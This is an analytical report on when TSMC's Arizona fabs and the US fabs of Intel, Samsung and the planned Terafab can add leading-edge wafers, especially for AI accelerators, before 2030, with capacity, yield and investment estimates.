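TSMC has the firmest dates of the three companies building leading-edge fabs in the United States. Its press release for the groundbreaking on 4 December 2026, which 聯合新聞網 carried, describes a Phoenix campus of about 2,000 acres that will make N4, N3, N2 and A14 wafers and package chips.

The release also promises more than 18,000 on-site jobs. The first three fabs account for 6,000 of those, according to TSMC's Arizona project page. Measured by jobs, the full campus is therefore about three times the size of the three fabs that have dates, and very little of the rest can deliver chips before 2030.

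### Where each fab stands

| Fab | Process | Status in December 2026 | Next dated milestone | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | in volume production since late 2024 | none | – |
| Second | N3 | building finished, tools going in | volume production, third quarter of 2027 | TSMC |
| Third | N2 and A16 | under construction since April 2025 | tool move-in, September 2027 | press report |
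| Fourth | N2 and A16, under TSMC's 2025 plan | early construction | none | – |
| Fifth | newer than A16, under the same plan | ground broken on 4 December | none | – |

In April 2026, Wei expected production at the second fab in the second half of 2027, Focus Taiwan reported. By October, he had narrowed that to the third quarter. Companies tend to narrow dates like this once tools are arriving.

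The fourth fab's schedule is harder to estimate. It broke ground in March 2026, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, a report on the December ceremony. In late April, TSMC executives still described only "initial work" there, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), so the March event probably marked the start of site preparation. If the fab still takes as long as the third one, counting from March 2026, its tools will arrive in August 2028 and it will begin production between May and August 2029. Wafers started after June 2029 are too late to count, so the fourth fab would contribute only a few thousand wafers even on this optimistic schedule.

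Trump told the December audience that the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips, meaning A14. TSMC has not confirmed this. It listed A14 among the processes for the whole campus but gave no A14 date for the fifth fab, as People News points out. The fifth fab is also unlikely to be first, because TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, and a fifth fab built at the pace of the third would start in 2030.

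### When the third fab will start

Published dates for the third fab range from 2027 to the end of the decade, partly because some are older than others. Until October 2025 TSMC had promised only that the fab would make 2-nanometre chips "before the end of the decade", according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, a forum copy of a press report. That month Wei said the company was preparing to bring N2 to Arizona sooner, but he gave no date. The tool schedule has since almost ruled out the newspaper's claim of 2027.

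In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, the journalist 周佳蓉, writing for 聯合新聞網, expected the third Arizona fab to contribute from 2028 at the earliest, ahead of the previous target. In his prepared remarks on TSMC's October call, Wei gave production dates for N3 fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Japan but none for the third Arizona fab.

The tool move-in date is the best available basis for estimating when the third fab will start volume production. If tools arrive in September 2027 and TSMC then needs nine to twelve months, as planned for the second fab, production will start between June and September 2028. If it needs two years, as it did at the first fab, production will start in September 2029, too late for any of the fab's chips to ship before 2030. The second half of 2028 is more likely, because TSMC now has experienced crews in Phoenix and will have been making N2 in Taiwan for nearly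 three years. But N2 will be new to the site and equipment is in short supply, so a start in 2029 would not be surprising.

### Wafers per month

TSMC does not publish a current capacity figure for each Arizona fab. On its project page, it says only that the campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers per month. In early 2025, TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* put the first fab at 10,000 wafers a month initially and 20,000 at full capacity. TSMC had given the same 20,000 figure when it announced the fab in 2020. In 2022, TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs to make more than 600,000 wafers a year between them, an average of more than 25,000 a month each.

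The next table gives estimates based on these figures for December of each year, in thousands of wafer starts per month. Each central estimate is followed by its range in brackets. None of the estimates comes from TSMC.

| Fab | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (N4) | 20 (20–25) | 20 (20–25) | 20 (20–25) | 20 (20–25) |
| Second (N3) | 0 | 6 (0–15) | 23 (4–30) | 25 (14–30) |
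| Third (N2, A16) | 0 | 0 | 6 (0–18) | 22 (3–30) |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0–19) |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20 (20–25) | 26 (20–40) | 49 (24–73) | 67 (37–104) |

In the central case, each new fab's output rises evenly over 18 months to a full capacity of 25,000 wafers a month. The second fab starts production midway through the third quarter of 2027, and the third starts a year after its tools arrive. The fourth starts too late to add noticeable output by December 2029.

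In the low case, each new fab has a capacity of 20,000 wafers and takes two years to ramp. The second fab starts a year late, and the third takes two years to go from tool move-in to production. In the high case, each new fab has a capacity of 30,000 wafers, ramps in one year, and starts at the early end of its range, which is May 2029 for the fourth fab. The high case is much less likely than the central one because everything would have to go right at several fabs at once.

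The high case is also the only one that reaches the scale TSMC plans for the finished site. In a January 2026 statement, reproduced on SemiWiki, the company said its plan would let it build "an independent Gigafab cluster" in Arizona. TSMC generally uses "Gigafab" for sites that handle 100,000 wafers a month or more. It gave no date for the cluster, and in the central case Arizona reaches only two-thirds of that capacity by the end of 2029.

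December figures also overstate what customers will receive in 2029, because chips shipped that year come from wafers started between July 2028 and June 2029. In the central case, Arizona starts about 570,000 wafers in those twelve months (48,000 a month), with a range of 290,000 to 870,000. The second fab supplies 46% of the central figure, the first 42% and the third 12%. A delay at the second fab would therefore reduce 2029 supply far more than a delay at the third, although the third will have the newer technology.

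### Who gets the wafers

Apple's chairman, Tim Cook, said at the December ceremony that Apple was the Phoenix site's first customer and is still its largest, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電鳳凰城P5新廠動土 蘋果、超微、博通大咖齊喊要更多產能*. Mint reports that Cook also said the site would make more than 100 million advanced chips for Apple products in 2026.

If the first fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, Apple's 100 million chips a year take between a third and three-quarters of its output, which leaves 5,500 to 13,000 wafers a month for all other customers. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on die size, which Cook did not give. A 30 cm wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor. If 90% of them work, Apple needs 14,500 wafers a month. If the average die is half that size, it needs about 7,000. These estimates suggest that the fab is running close to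 the capacity in the press reports, because a half-full fab could hardly supply Apple's larger figure and other customers as well.

AMD is one of those customers. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had shipped millions of its top EPYC processors made in Arizona. EPYC chips are server CPUs, not accelerators.

Nvidia's wafers matter most for the supply of AI accelerators. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made in Phoenix for Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia accelerators that uses a 5-nanometre-class process. Nvidia, Broadcom and Qualcomm remain customers of TSMC's US fabs, according to Inquisitr's *Trump to join TSMC groundbreaking amid $265 billion US chip pledge*. This list of customers doesn't show how many wafers each company gets. If Apple's share is near the upper estimate, accelerators can have only a small part of the first fab's capacity. The accelerator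 dies also still have to be shipped to Asia for advanced packaging.

A larger share of the second fab's output will probably go to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which covers accelerators, CPUs and network chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones brought in 21%, according to 张's transcript. If the second fab has a similar mix of customers, about two-thirds of its wafers will go to high-performance computing, and some of those will be for accelerators.

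Customers want more wafers. "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," Wei joked at an event in December, and Su asked for more anyway a few minutes later. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said he often asks Wei for extra capacity too. Broadcom competes with Nvidia for the same wafers because it helps cloud companies design their own accelerators. Even the third fab will not be reserved for AI, since Wei listed smartphones alongside high-performance computing and AI when he described its purpose, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025).

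### Why new nodes start in Taiwan

N4 entered volume production in Taiwan in 2022 and in Arizona at the end of 2024. N3 production began in Taiwan in December 2022 and will take more than four and a half years to reach Arizona. The lag between Taiwan and Arizona should be about three years for N2, from the last quarter of 2025 to the second half of 2028.

Arizona lags Taiwan mainly because a process isn't finished when volume production begins. Engineers keep changing steps to raise yield, and the people who developed the process need to work closely with those who run it. Most of TSMC's development engineers are in Taiwan. A second site that started at the same time would have to copy a process that was still changing, and the company would pay twice to solve the same problems. Solving them is expensive even at one location. On its July call, TSMC said it expected the steep N2 ramp in Taiwan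 to cut its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026.

Arizona is likely to stay at least one generation behind Taiwan through the end of 2029, because Taiwan should have moved to a newer node by the time N2 reaches Arizona. TSMC plans trial ("risk") production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028, followed in 2029 by two successors, A13 and A12. TSMC also plans a research and development centre in Phoenix, which might eventually shorten the lag, but not for any node that will be in volume production before 2030.

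This lag matters less for AI chips than for phone chips. Apple usually moves its phone processors to a new node as soon as TSMC can make them in volume. Accelerator designers have waited longer, partly because defects reduce yield more on very large dies. Nvidia kept Blackwell on a 5-nanometre-class process although N3 had been available since late 2022, and moved to N3 only with the next generation, Rubin. If that pattern holds, N3 will still be an important process for accelerators in 2028, so AI customers will want the chips the second Arizona fab makes.

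The first fab has a less certain future in AI. TSMC's 5-nanometre revenue was around $13 billion in both the first and third quarters of 2026, while its 3-nanometre revenue rose by about 70%, from roughly $9 billion to more than $15 billion. These figures are slightly too high because they apply TSMC's percentages of wafer revenue to its total revenue. TSMC is limiting 5-nanometre output by converting tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, so flat revenue doesn't prove that demand is weak, but the difference does show that customers want more capacity at 3 nanometres. As Blackwell gives way to newer accelerators, a growing share of Arizona's N4 wafers will probably go to CPUs, phones and network chips. TSMC could convert the first fab to N3 as well, but the conversions it has described are all in Taiwan.

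A16, the third fab's most relevant process for AI chips, delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. TSMC designed it for AI accelerators and other high-performance chips. It was due to be ready for production in the second half of 2026, though 周佳蓉 notes that volumes depend on customers' product schedules. In October, Wei said tight electricity supplies would not speed up the switch to backside power delivery. He thought some accelerators might use it but phone chips did not need it.

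TSMC's earlier plans put A16 in the third fab, but the December release lists only N4, N3, N2 and A14 for Arizona. The company often treats A16 as part of the N2 family, so the omission may not reflect a change of plan. If A16 stays in Taiwan for longer, Arizona's newest wafers in 2029 will be better suited to phones and CPUs than to the most advanced accelerators.

### The 30% claim

In April 2025 TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once the site was complete. People often repeat the figure without that condition. At the time, TSMC planned six logic fabs there and gave no completion date.

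The first two fabs make chips on older nodes, so only the other four would count towards the claimed 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond. At 25,000 wafers a month each, those four would make 100,000, which would be 30% if TSMC's worldwide capacity at these nodes were about 330,000. In the central case, one of the four will be close to full capacity at the end of 2029 and another will be about to start.

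Arizona's share on that date depends on TSMC's worldwide capacity, which the company does not publish but which can be roughly estimated from its revenue. N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or up to $3.7 billion. At $30,000 a wafer, a price often cited in the press, that is about 40,000 wafers a month. TSMC started those wafers in the spring, early in the ramp, so 40,000 is a conservative estimate of average capacity in 2026.

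In the spring, TSMC forecast that its N2-family capacity would grow 70% a year, which would raise it from 40,000 wafers a month to roughly 115,000 in 2028. Capacity would then reach about 150,000 in 2029 if growth slowed to 30%, or about 200,000 if it continued at 70%. Any separate A14 capacity would be additional. In July, Wei said growth would now be faster than 70% a year.

| Arizona capacity for N2 and newer, December 2029 | Share if TSMC has 150,000 worldwide | Share if TSMC has 200,000 worldwide |
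|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (low case) | 2% | 1.5% |
| 22,000 (central case) | 15% | 11% |
| 49,000 (high case) | 33% | 25% |

Arizona's likely share at the end of 2029 is therefore 10–15%, less than half the claimed share. It could reach 30% only if both Arizona fabs ran ahead of any firm schedule and Taiwan grew more slowly than TSMC now says it will. The least certain input to this estimate is the wafer price, and a lower price would imply more wafers worldwide and a smaller Arizona share.

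The share is even lower, about 4%, when measured by chips shipped during 2029. The third fab will start fewer than 6,000 wafers a month on average between July 2028 and June 2029, when TSMC's worldwide capacity should average at least 130,000 a month.

TSMC's construction plans are also weighted toward Taiwan. The 13 fabs it is planning there include packaging plants, so not all of them will add logic wafers. But TSMC is already ramping N2 at several fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, while its first N2 fab in Arizona is still under construction. Even for N3, one new fab in Tainan will start up before the second Arizona fab, and another will follow it.

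TSMC's 30% compares its Arizona fabs with its other fabs, while Lutnick's target, as he described it at the ceremony, is 40% of the cutting-edge chips the United States uses, with 50% to follow. Arizona could therefore meet either figure and still fall well short of the other.

### What the $265 billion covers

TSMC's announced investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022 (TSMC (2022)), $65 billion for three fabs in 2024, $165 billion in 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The $265 billion will pay for 12 leading-edge and packaging facilities, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC is more guarded on its project page, where it describes six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as "plans underway" and says it announced an "intent"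 in July to build several more.

| Part of the plan | Announced cost | Can it supply chips before 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| First three fabs | $65 billion | yes, though the third only a little |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth fabs, two packaging plants, research centre | $100 billion | packaging perhaps; wafers almost none |
| Four or more further plants | $100 billion | no |

Only the top row has production or tool dates for logic wafers, and it accounts for a quarter of the money. The $65 billion figure is from 2024, and TSMC may spend more than that on the three fabs, since Wei said in July that tool prices had risen.

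TSMC can pay for the fabs it has scheduled, so a shortage of money is unlikely to delay the second or third. The Korea Times reports that the government awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. Together these equal 18% of the announced cost of the first three fabs. TSMC also held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026.

TSMC could not spend all of the later $200 billion by the end of 2029 without severely cutting its expansion elsewhere. Analysts' forecasts of its worldwide capital budget for 2027 average $75 billion, while UBS, among the more optimistic, expects $90 billion, according to figures that 张 cites. Even if TSMC spent $90 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, Arizona's later phases would take up nearly three-quarters of the total. Much of the $265 billion will therefore be spent in the 2030s, if customers still want the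 chips.

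## Intel, Samsung and Terafab: the other US sources of advanced logic

TSMC's customers want more Arizona wafers than it can supply. The other potential US sources of leading-edge wafers are Intel, Samsung, and Terafab, a factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas. The table compares them on the factors that determine whether they can add to the supply of AI chips before 2030.

| | Intel | Samsung (Taylor) | Terafab |
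|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 18A now, 18A-P from 2027, 14A from 2028 | 2 nanometres | 2 nanometres intended, source undecided |
| Capacity, in wafers a month | about 30,000 in mid-2026, growing | goal of 50,000, no date | first goal of 100,000, no firm date |
| Reported yield | 70% | 55–80%, probably not at Taylor | none, nothing in production |
| Outside customers | one for 18A-P, unnamed | Tesla; Broadcom and Arm less certain | mainly its owners |
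| AI accelerators for data centres | no named product | some Tesla chips | planned, mostly for use in space |

### Why designs are hard to move

A foundry gives its customers a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that design software uses to model the manufacturing process. The kit includes the design rules, such as how close together two wires may run. Designers build most of a chip from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that software places on the die. They also license larger blocks, such as the circuits that connect the chip to HBM. Each cell or block works on only one process because its exact shape depends on that process's design rules.

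A company that moves a chip from TSMC to Intel or Samsung can keep its description of what the chip computes, but it has to redo most of the later design and testing work. Its engineers replace the cells and blocks with the new foundry's versions, lay out the die again, and recheck timing, power and heat. The company then pays for new masks (the patterned plates used to print each layer), makes test chips, and runs the finished product for months to see whether it fails early. By common industry estimates, designing a large chip on these nodes costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a move repeats much of that cost.

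Wei runs the main competitor of Intel and Samsung and has an interest in making a switch to them sound slow, so his estimate of two to three years to prepare a product may be too high. But Intel's timetable for its next process, 14A, isn't much faster. Intel (2026) released a nearly final version of the 14A design kit in October 2026, and outside customers should reach high-volume production in 2029, according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026).

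A company can prepare one chip for two foundries if it pays for both versions. Tesla is doing this with AI5, a chip for its robots, cars and data centres that both TSMC and Samsung will make. Tesla completed the AI5 design on 15 April 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production*. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reported that three months later a Samsung engineer wrote that Samsung's version had reached tape-out, when a finished design is sent off to have its masks made. Much of the work on the two versions must have overlapped, so the three-month gap doesn't show how long it takes to move a design from one foundry to another.

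By Wei's figures, a company that decides in December 2026 to move a chip to Intel or Samsung would have it ready for production between December 2028 and December 2029. Wafers must start by June 2029 to add to chip supply before 2030. Nearly all the AI chips that Intel and Samsung could deliver in time will therefore come from designs that customers have already begun for those foundries.

### Intel's 18A: capacity and yield

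Intel makes 18A wafers at Fab 52 in Arizona and at a site in Hillsboro, Oregon. BlueFin Research Partners, which advises investors, estimated their combined output at about 30,000 wafers a month in July 2026, TechSpot reports. That is about 50% more than the output of TSMC's first Arizona fab. Intel's output has probably grown since, because 18A production rose by more than 50% in the second quarter alone, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026).

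Intel also raised its 2026 capital budget in July to more than $20 billion and forecast a significantly larger one for 2027, nearly all of it for US sites. It was ordering tools early and speeding up work on cleanrooms. Most of the extra output before 2030 will have to come from filling Fab 52 and Oregon, because Fab 62 should begin operating only at the end of 2028. With an 18-month ramp, the wafers Fab 62 starts by the end of June 2029 would total about one month's worth at full capacity.

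Tan told a conference in November that 18A yield was "horrible" when he took over in March 2025 and had reached 70%. He didn't say what the figure measured, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* points out. It may count all working dies, or only those that run fast enough to sell. In October 2025 Intel expected to reach the industry's usual yields only in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind* (2025). As late as March 2026 its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that some wafers yielded far fewer good chips than others.

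A 70% yield on Intel's processors doesn't mean 70% on an AI chip, because large dies catch more defects. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose Tan's 70% applies to a die of 1 square centimetre. D is then about 0.36, and only 6% of dies of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest a scanner can print, would be free of defects. BlueFin's estimate is much better. It put D at about 0.1, which gives 90% for the small die and 45% for the large one.

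| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (BlueFin) | 90% | 45% |
| 0.36 (Tan's 70%, if for a 1 cm² die) | 70% | 6% |

The two estimates are consistent only if Tan was describing a larger die or excluding chips that work but run too slowly. Designers can also salvage many large dies by switching off the faulty parts, so real yields on AI chips are higher than this model predicts. Still, an accelerator designer would want to see D close to BlueFin's figure before ordering much from Intel, and Intel's published figures don't establish whether it is.

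### Who uses Intel's wafers

Intel uses almost all of its 18A wafers for its own processors, including the Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake laptop chips and the Clearwater Forest server processor. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers brought in $293 million of Intel Foundry's $5.8 billion in revenue, or 5%. Their share of 18A wafers is probably even lower, because that revenue isn't limited to 18A.

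Competition for wafers inside Intel is growing. Its data-centre sales rose 78% over the year to the third quarter, and Tan called increasing the supply of Xeon server processors his "immediate priority". The next Xeon, Diamond Rapids, should enter volume production during 2027 on 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026), a German-language report on Intel's results. Intel is also offering 18A-P to outside customers. In November Microsoft reserved several years of Xeon supply, including Diamond Rapids, which gives Intel another reason to use the wafers for its own chips.

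Weak PC sales could free some 18A capacity, because laptop chips are among the main products made on it. Intel expects the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. But as long as Xeon server chips are in short supply, Intel will probably use spare wafers for those first.

Tan signed the first outside customer for the 18A family in November 2026. He announced the deal on stage in Austin, and Intel's technology chief later said it was for 18A-P. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that Intel did not publish the customer's name or the size of the order, and that the claim did not appear in any press release or regulatory filing.

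The effect on AI supply depends heavily on who the customer is. Apple and Nvidia have both been rumoured. Trade publications reported in October 2025 that Intel would make Maia 2, Microsoft's AI accelerator, on 18A or 18A-P, which Intel neither confirmed nor denied. Microsoft had committed in 2024 to using 18A for a data-centre chip. If the product is Maia, Intel could be making an AI accelerator in the United States well before 2030. An Apple order would more likely be for phone or computer chips.

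When production begins depends on when the customer started designing its chip, which the contract date doesn't show. A customer that started designing in November would be ready for production between late 2028 and late 2029, too late to get many chips before 2030. One that has worked with Intel's design kits for a year or two could start production in 2027 or 2028, and Intel has been making trial batches of 18A-P since June 2026. The customer may well have started early, since few companies sign for a process they haven't tested.

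Few other such designs are probably under way. When Tan arrived in 2025, he considered keeping 18A for Intel's own products because the large customers who choose their processes years ahead had already passed it over. He changed his mind after some companies asked about 18A-P, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026). As of March 2026, none had publicly committed. Companies that were still only inquiring that spring have little time left to get chips from Intel by 2029.

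Intel also designs its own AI chips. It is preparing a graphics processor for inference, the GPU D-series, but did not say which manufacturing process the chip would use when it described it in October. Intel's business designing custom chips for other companies is growing fast because of networking products, and Tan said in July that it would "eventually" extend to accelerators. Neither plan includes a date for supplying accelerators made on 18A.

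### What a 14A order could deliver

Intel plans trial production of its own products on the 14A process in the second half of 2027 and committed in mid-2026 to high-volume production in 2028. Coral Rapids, the Xeon that follows Diamond Rapids, should be the first major product made on 14A. TechSpot puts both stages a year later for outside customers, in 2028 and 2029.

If a company orders 14A wafers now, its high-volume production could begin in January 2029 at the earliest on this schedule. With an 18-month ramp, a line with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would then produce 20,000 wafers by the end of June 2029, the equivalent of one month at full output. TSMC's Arizona fabs would produce about 570,000 over the twelve months that determine 2029 shipments. If the company's production begins in July 2029, the order adds nothing before 2030.

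Fab location also limits 14A supply. Intel plans to start high-volume production at D1X, its development fab in Oregon, and to use Ohio as the second site. The Ohio site won't operate before 2030, so all 14A wafers before then have to come from Oregon, and Intel's own Xeons will need many of them.

Intel would also have to spend heavily on a 14A customer well before it received any revenue, its head of investor relations, John Pitzer, said in late 2025 (HotHardware, *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*, 2025). Intel can afford this more easily now because it has raised $23 billion by selling shares, as it reported with its third-quarter results. But the money can't shorten a customer's design work, so 14A will matter very little for AI chips in 2029, though it could matter a good deal in the early 2030s.

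### Samsung in Taylor

Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung will run a third version of its 2-nanometre process, called SF2P+, at Taylor. Samsung aims for a capacity there of about 50,000 wafers a month, roughly as much as TSMC's first two Arizona fabs together, but has not given a date for reaching it.

Reports differ on when Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, starts production. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) described an early start for Tesla, and the Russian-language *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (CNews, 2026) expected trial production by the beginning of October. But in early December, news reports still expected the fab to start operating later that month. The September reports were probably premature, or described tests of individual steps. The dates differ by only a few months, and all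 these reports expect mass production to start in 2027.

Published yields for Samsung's 2-nanometre process vary widely. Industry estimates in April were 50–60%, compared with 80–90% for TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported about 55% in August, and a month later CNews reported a rise to roughly 80%. Such a large jump within weeks is hard to believe, and the figures may describe different chips. They also probably come from Samsung's Korean lines, because its Taylor plant had not yet begun trial production. Samsung still has to show that the process works as well in Texas.

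Tesla is the only customer with a published contract at Taylor, a $16.5 billion deal that runs to the end of 2033. If Samsung delivers from 2027, Tesla will pay an average of about $2.4 billion a year. At $20,000–30,000 a wafer, that buys 6,500 to 10,000 wafers a month, or 13–20% of the fab's capacity goal. Tesla could order more than the contract's value.

Other customers are less certain. CNews reports that orders from Tesla, Broadcom and Arm may already fill Taylor for years. A month later, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) still described Broadcom's orders as "potential" and dependent on how well Taylor performs. Of these customers, Broadcom would matter most for AI supply because of its accelerator work. If it hasn't committed by now, it will struggle to get many chips from Taylor before 2030, unless it has already begun designing for Samsung's process.

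Most of Tesla's chips will probably end up outside data centres. *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production* (Kim, 2026) reports that AI5 has a performance target of up to 2,500 trillion operations a second. Musk considers the chip more powerful than cars need for now, so Tesla will send the first ones to its Optimus robots and its own AI data centres. The data-centre chips could replace some accelerators that Tesla would otherwise buy. Samsung alone will make the next chip, AI6, which Tesla wants for self-driving and robots. AI6 has slipped by about six months, and volume production is now due towards late 2027.

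Samsung can afford to run its Taylor fab at a loss for years while it waits for customers. Kim cites analysts' estimates that memory chips earned about 94% of Samsung's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while the division that includes the foundry lost money. But the memory profits also give Samsung less reason to install tools it has no orders for, so the fab will probably reach 50,000 wafers a month only if Samsung wins a second large customer.

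### Terafab

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which had just bought his AI company xAI. He said the chip industry couldn't expand fast enough for his plans, so his companies had to build their own fab. They intend to make logic chips, memory and masks, and to package and test the chips, all on one site.

Terafab's planned scale is far beyond that of any existing fab. It is to start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to 1 million, on a 2-nanometre process, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together* (2026). Musk's final goal is to produce enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 50 times the world's current AI chip output, which he puts at about 20 gigawatts a year. About 80% of the chips would go to satellites that would run AI models in orbit.

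His companies' budget is large too, but it fits the first goal much better than the last. The original price was $20 billion. In May SpaceX told Grimes County, northwest of Houston, that it would invest $55 billion and possibly as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). TSMC announced $65 billion for its first three Arizona fabs, which should start about 70,000 wafers a month at full capacity. At that ratio:

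- $55 billion buys a capacity of about 59,000 wafers a month;
- $119 billion buys about 128,000;
- 1 million wafers a month would cost around $930 billion.

These figures overstate Terafab's logic capacity, because its budget also has to cover memory and packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the initial investment, for the first stage, at only $16.8 billion, enough for about 18,000 wafers a month by the same calculation.

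Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion 'TeraFab' chip project* noted that Musk gave no production date at the launch. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), an article on a Charlotte news site, mentions test chips in 2027 and a "2028 timeline", but neither date is good evidence of volume production. Test chips in 2027 are conceivable because SpaceX began building a research facility in Austin in April 2026, and a research line can be small.

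Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has its own 2-nanometre process. Intel joined Terafab in April, promising to help "refactor silicon fab technology", which could mean anything from giving advice to granting a full licence. On 3 October, Musk confirmed that SpaceX was also talking to TSMC. Intel's and TSMC's processes are incompatible, so the talks suggest that SpaceX had not decided which process Terafab would run. Until it does, engineers can't finalise a tool list or design the chips. Musk also says that his companies will keep buying from TSMC and Samsung, which is sensible because their own wafers are still far off.

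### TSMC's interest in Texas

TSMC confirmed the Terafab talks on its earnings call on 15 October 2026. According to 张's transcript, Wei said the company was discussing with a customer that plans to build a fab, namely Terafab, whether TSMC could use the capacity. When an analyst asked who would own and operate such a fab, Wei replied that various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC must operate it.

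He also confirmed for the first time that TSMC was considering US sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and had sent a team there for a full evaluation. NOWNEWS (2026), a Taiwanese news site, added that TSMC had not decided on the location or form of cooperation. Neither TSMC nor SpaceX appears to have announced an agreement since, and TSMC's planned US investment total had not changed by early December.

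If TSMC operated Terafab, that would remove the fab's biggest technical problem, because it would use a process that already works. TSMC's customers could also have chips made there without redesigning them. But the fab would need engineers and scarce tools that TSMC could otherwise send to Arizona or Taiwan. It would therefore add less to world supply than its own output, unless SpaceX's money paid for engineers and tools that TSMC could not have obtained itself.

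An agreement now would probably still come too late. If SpaceX began the main building on 1 August 2026, which is generous, and built at the pace of TSMC's third Arizona fab, production would begin between October 2029 and January 2030, after the last useful wafers have to start. If Terafab instead matched the two years that Taiwan's largest fabs took in VerWey's data, and ramped to 100,000 wafers a month over 18 months, it would start about 336,000 wafers in time. That would be a big contribution, but SpaceX has never built a leading-edge fab and doesn't yet have a manufacturing process. The chance that it matches the world's most experienced builders is very small, so a sensible estimate of Terafab's contribution before 2030 is zero.

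A separate TSMC site in Texas would be later still, since the company was only evaluating locations in October.

### Spare capacity when TSMC is full

The next table gives rough estimates, in thousands, of the wafers Intel and Samsung will start in an average month between July 2028 and June 2029, for chips shipped in 2029. Ranges are in brackets.

| | All leading-edge wafers | Wafers for data-centre AI accelerators |
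|---|---|---|
| Intel, 18A and 14A | 45 (30–60) | 2 (0–9) |
| Samsung, Taylor | 25 (10–50) | 3 (0–15) |
| Both | 70 (40–110) | 5 (0–24) |

In the central case, Intel's output grows 50% from BlueFin's figure, Samsung reaches half its goal at Taylor, and accelerators take 5% of Intel's wafers and 10% of Samsung's. In the high case, Intel's output doubles, Samsung reaches its full goal, and accelerators take 15% of Intel's wafers and 30% of Samsung's. In the low case, Intel's output doesn't grow, Samsung makes little beyond the Tesla contract, and neither company gets any accelerator orders. Some evidence supports the wafer totals, but the accelerator shares are guesses because neither company has published an order from which to calculate them.

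The best argument that these fabs matter starts with their wafer volume, shown in the left-hand column. Intel and Samsung together should start more wafers than TSMC does in Arizona, where the central estimate for the same period is 48,000 a month. Their fabs are also already running or close to it, so their output doesn't depend on an unfinished building. And a customer who cannot get wafers from TSMC has a strong reason to accept a weaker process. This is already happening at Samsung, whose foundry lines were only about half full in late 2024. By August 2026 its 4-nanometre line in Korea had been running at full capacity for months and it was raising prices, according to CNews and Tom's Hardware.

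These fabs can increase the supply of AI accelerators even if they never make one. When Tesla has Samsung make AI6, it needs fewer wafers from TSMC. When a cloud company buys an Intel Xeon because AMD has sold out, AMD needs fewer TSMC wafers to meet demand. TSMC can give the freed capacity to accelerator designers, who don't have to move their chips to another foundry. The 25,000 wafers a month from Samsung's Taylor fab would equal about a fifth of TSMC's estimated N2-family capacity in 2028, so Taylor could noticeably ease demand on TSMC if most of the fab's customers would otherwise have gone there. Designers can also move their simpler chips first and keep their most valuable ones at TSMC.

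The argument against these fabs materially changing AI chip supply before 2030 rests on who has ordered from them. Intel has one outside customer for 18A-P, whom it won't name, and plenty of uses for its own wafers. Samsung's one confirmed customer wants chips mainly for cars and robots. An accelerator designer that leaves TSMC today is unlikely to get more than a few months of early output elsewhere before 2030, on a process less proven for large dies. Intel's extra Xeons will also free fewer TSMC wafers for AI chips than their number implies, because some will meet demand that no other supplier could have served, and TSMC will divide any wafers it saves among phone chips, CPUs and AI chips.

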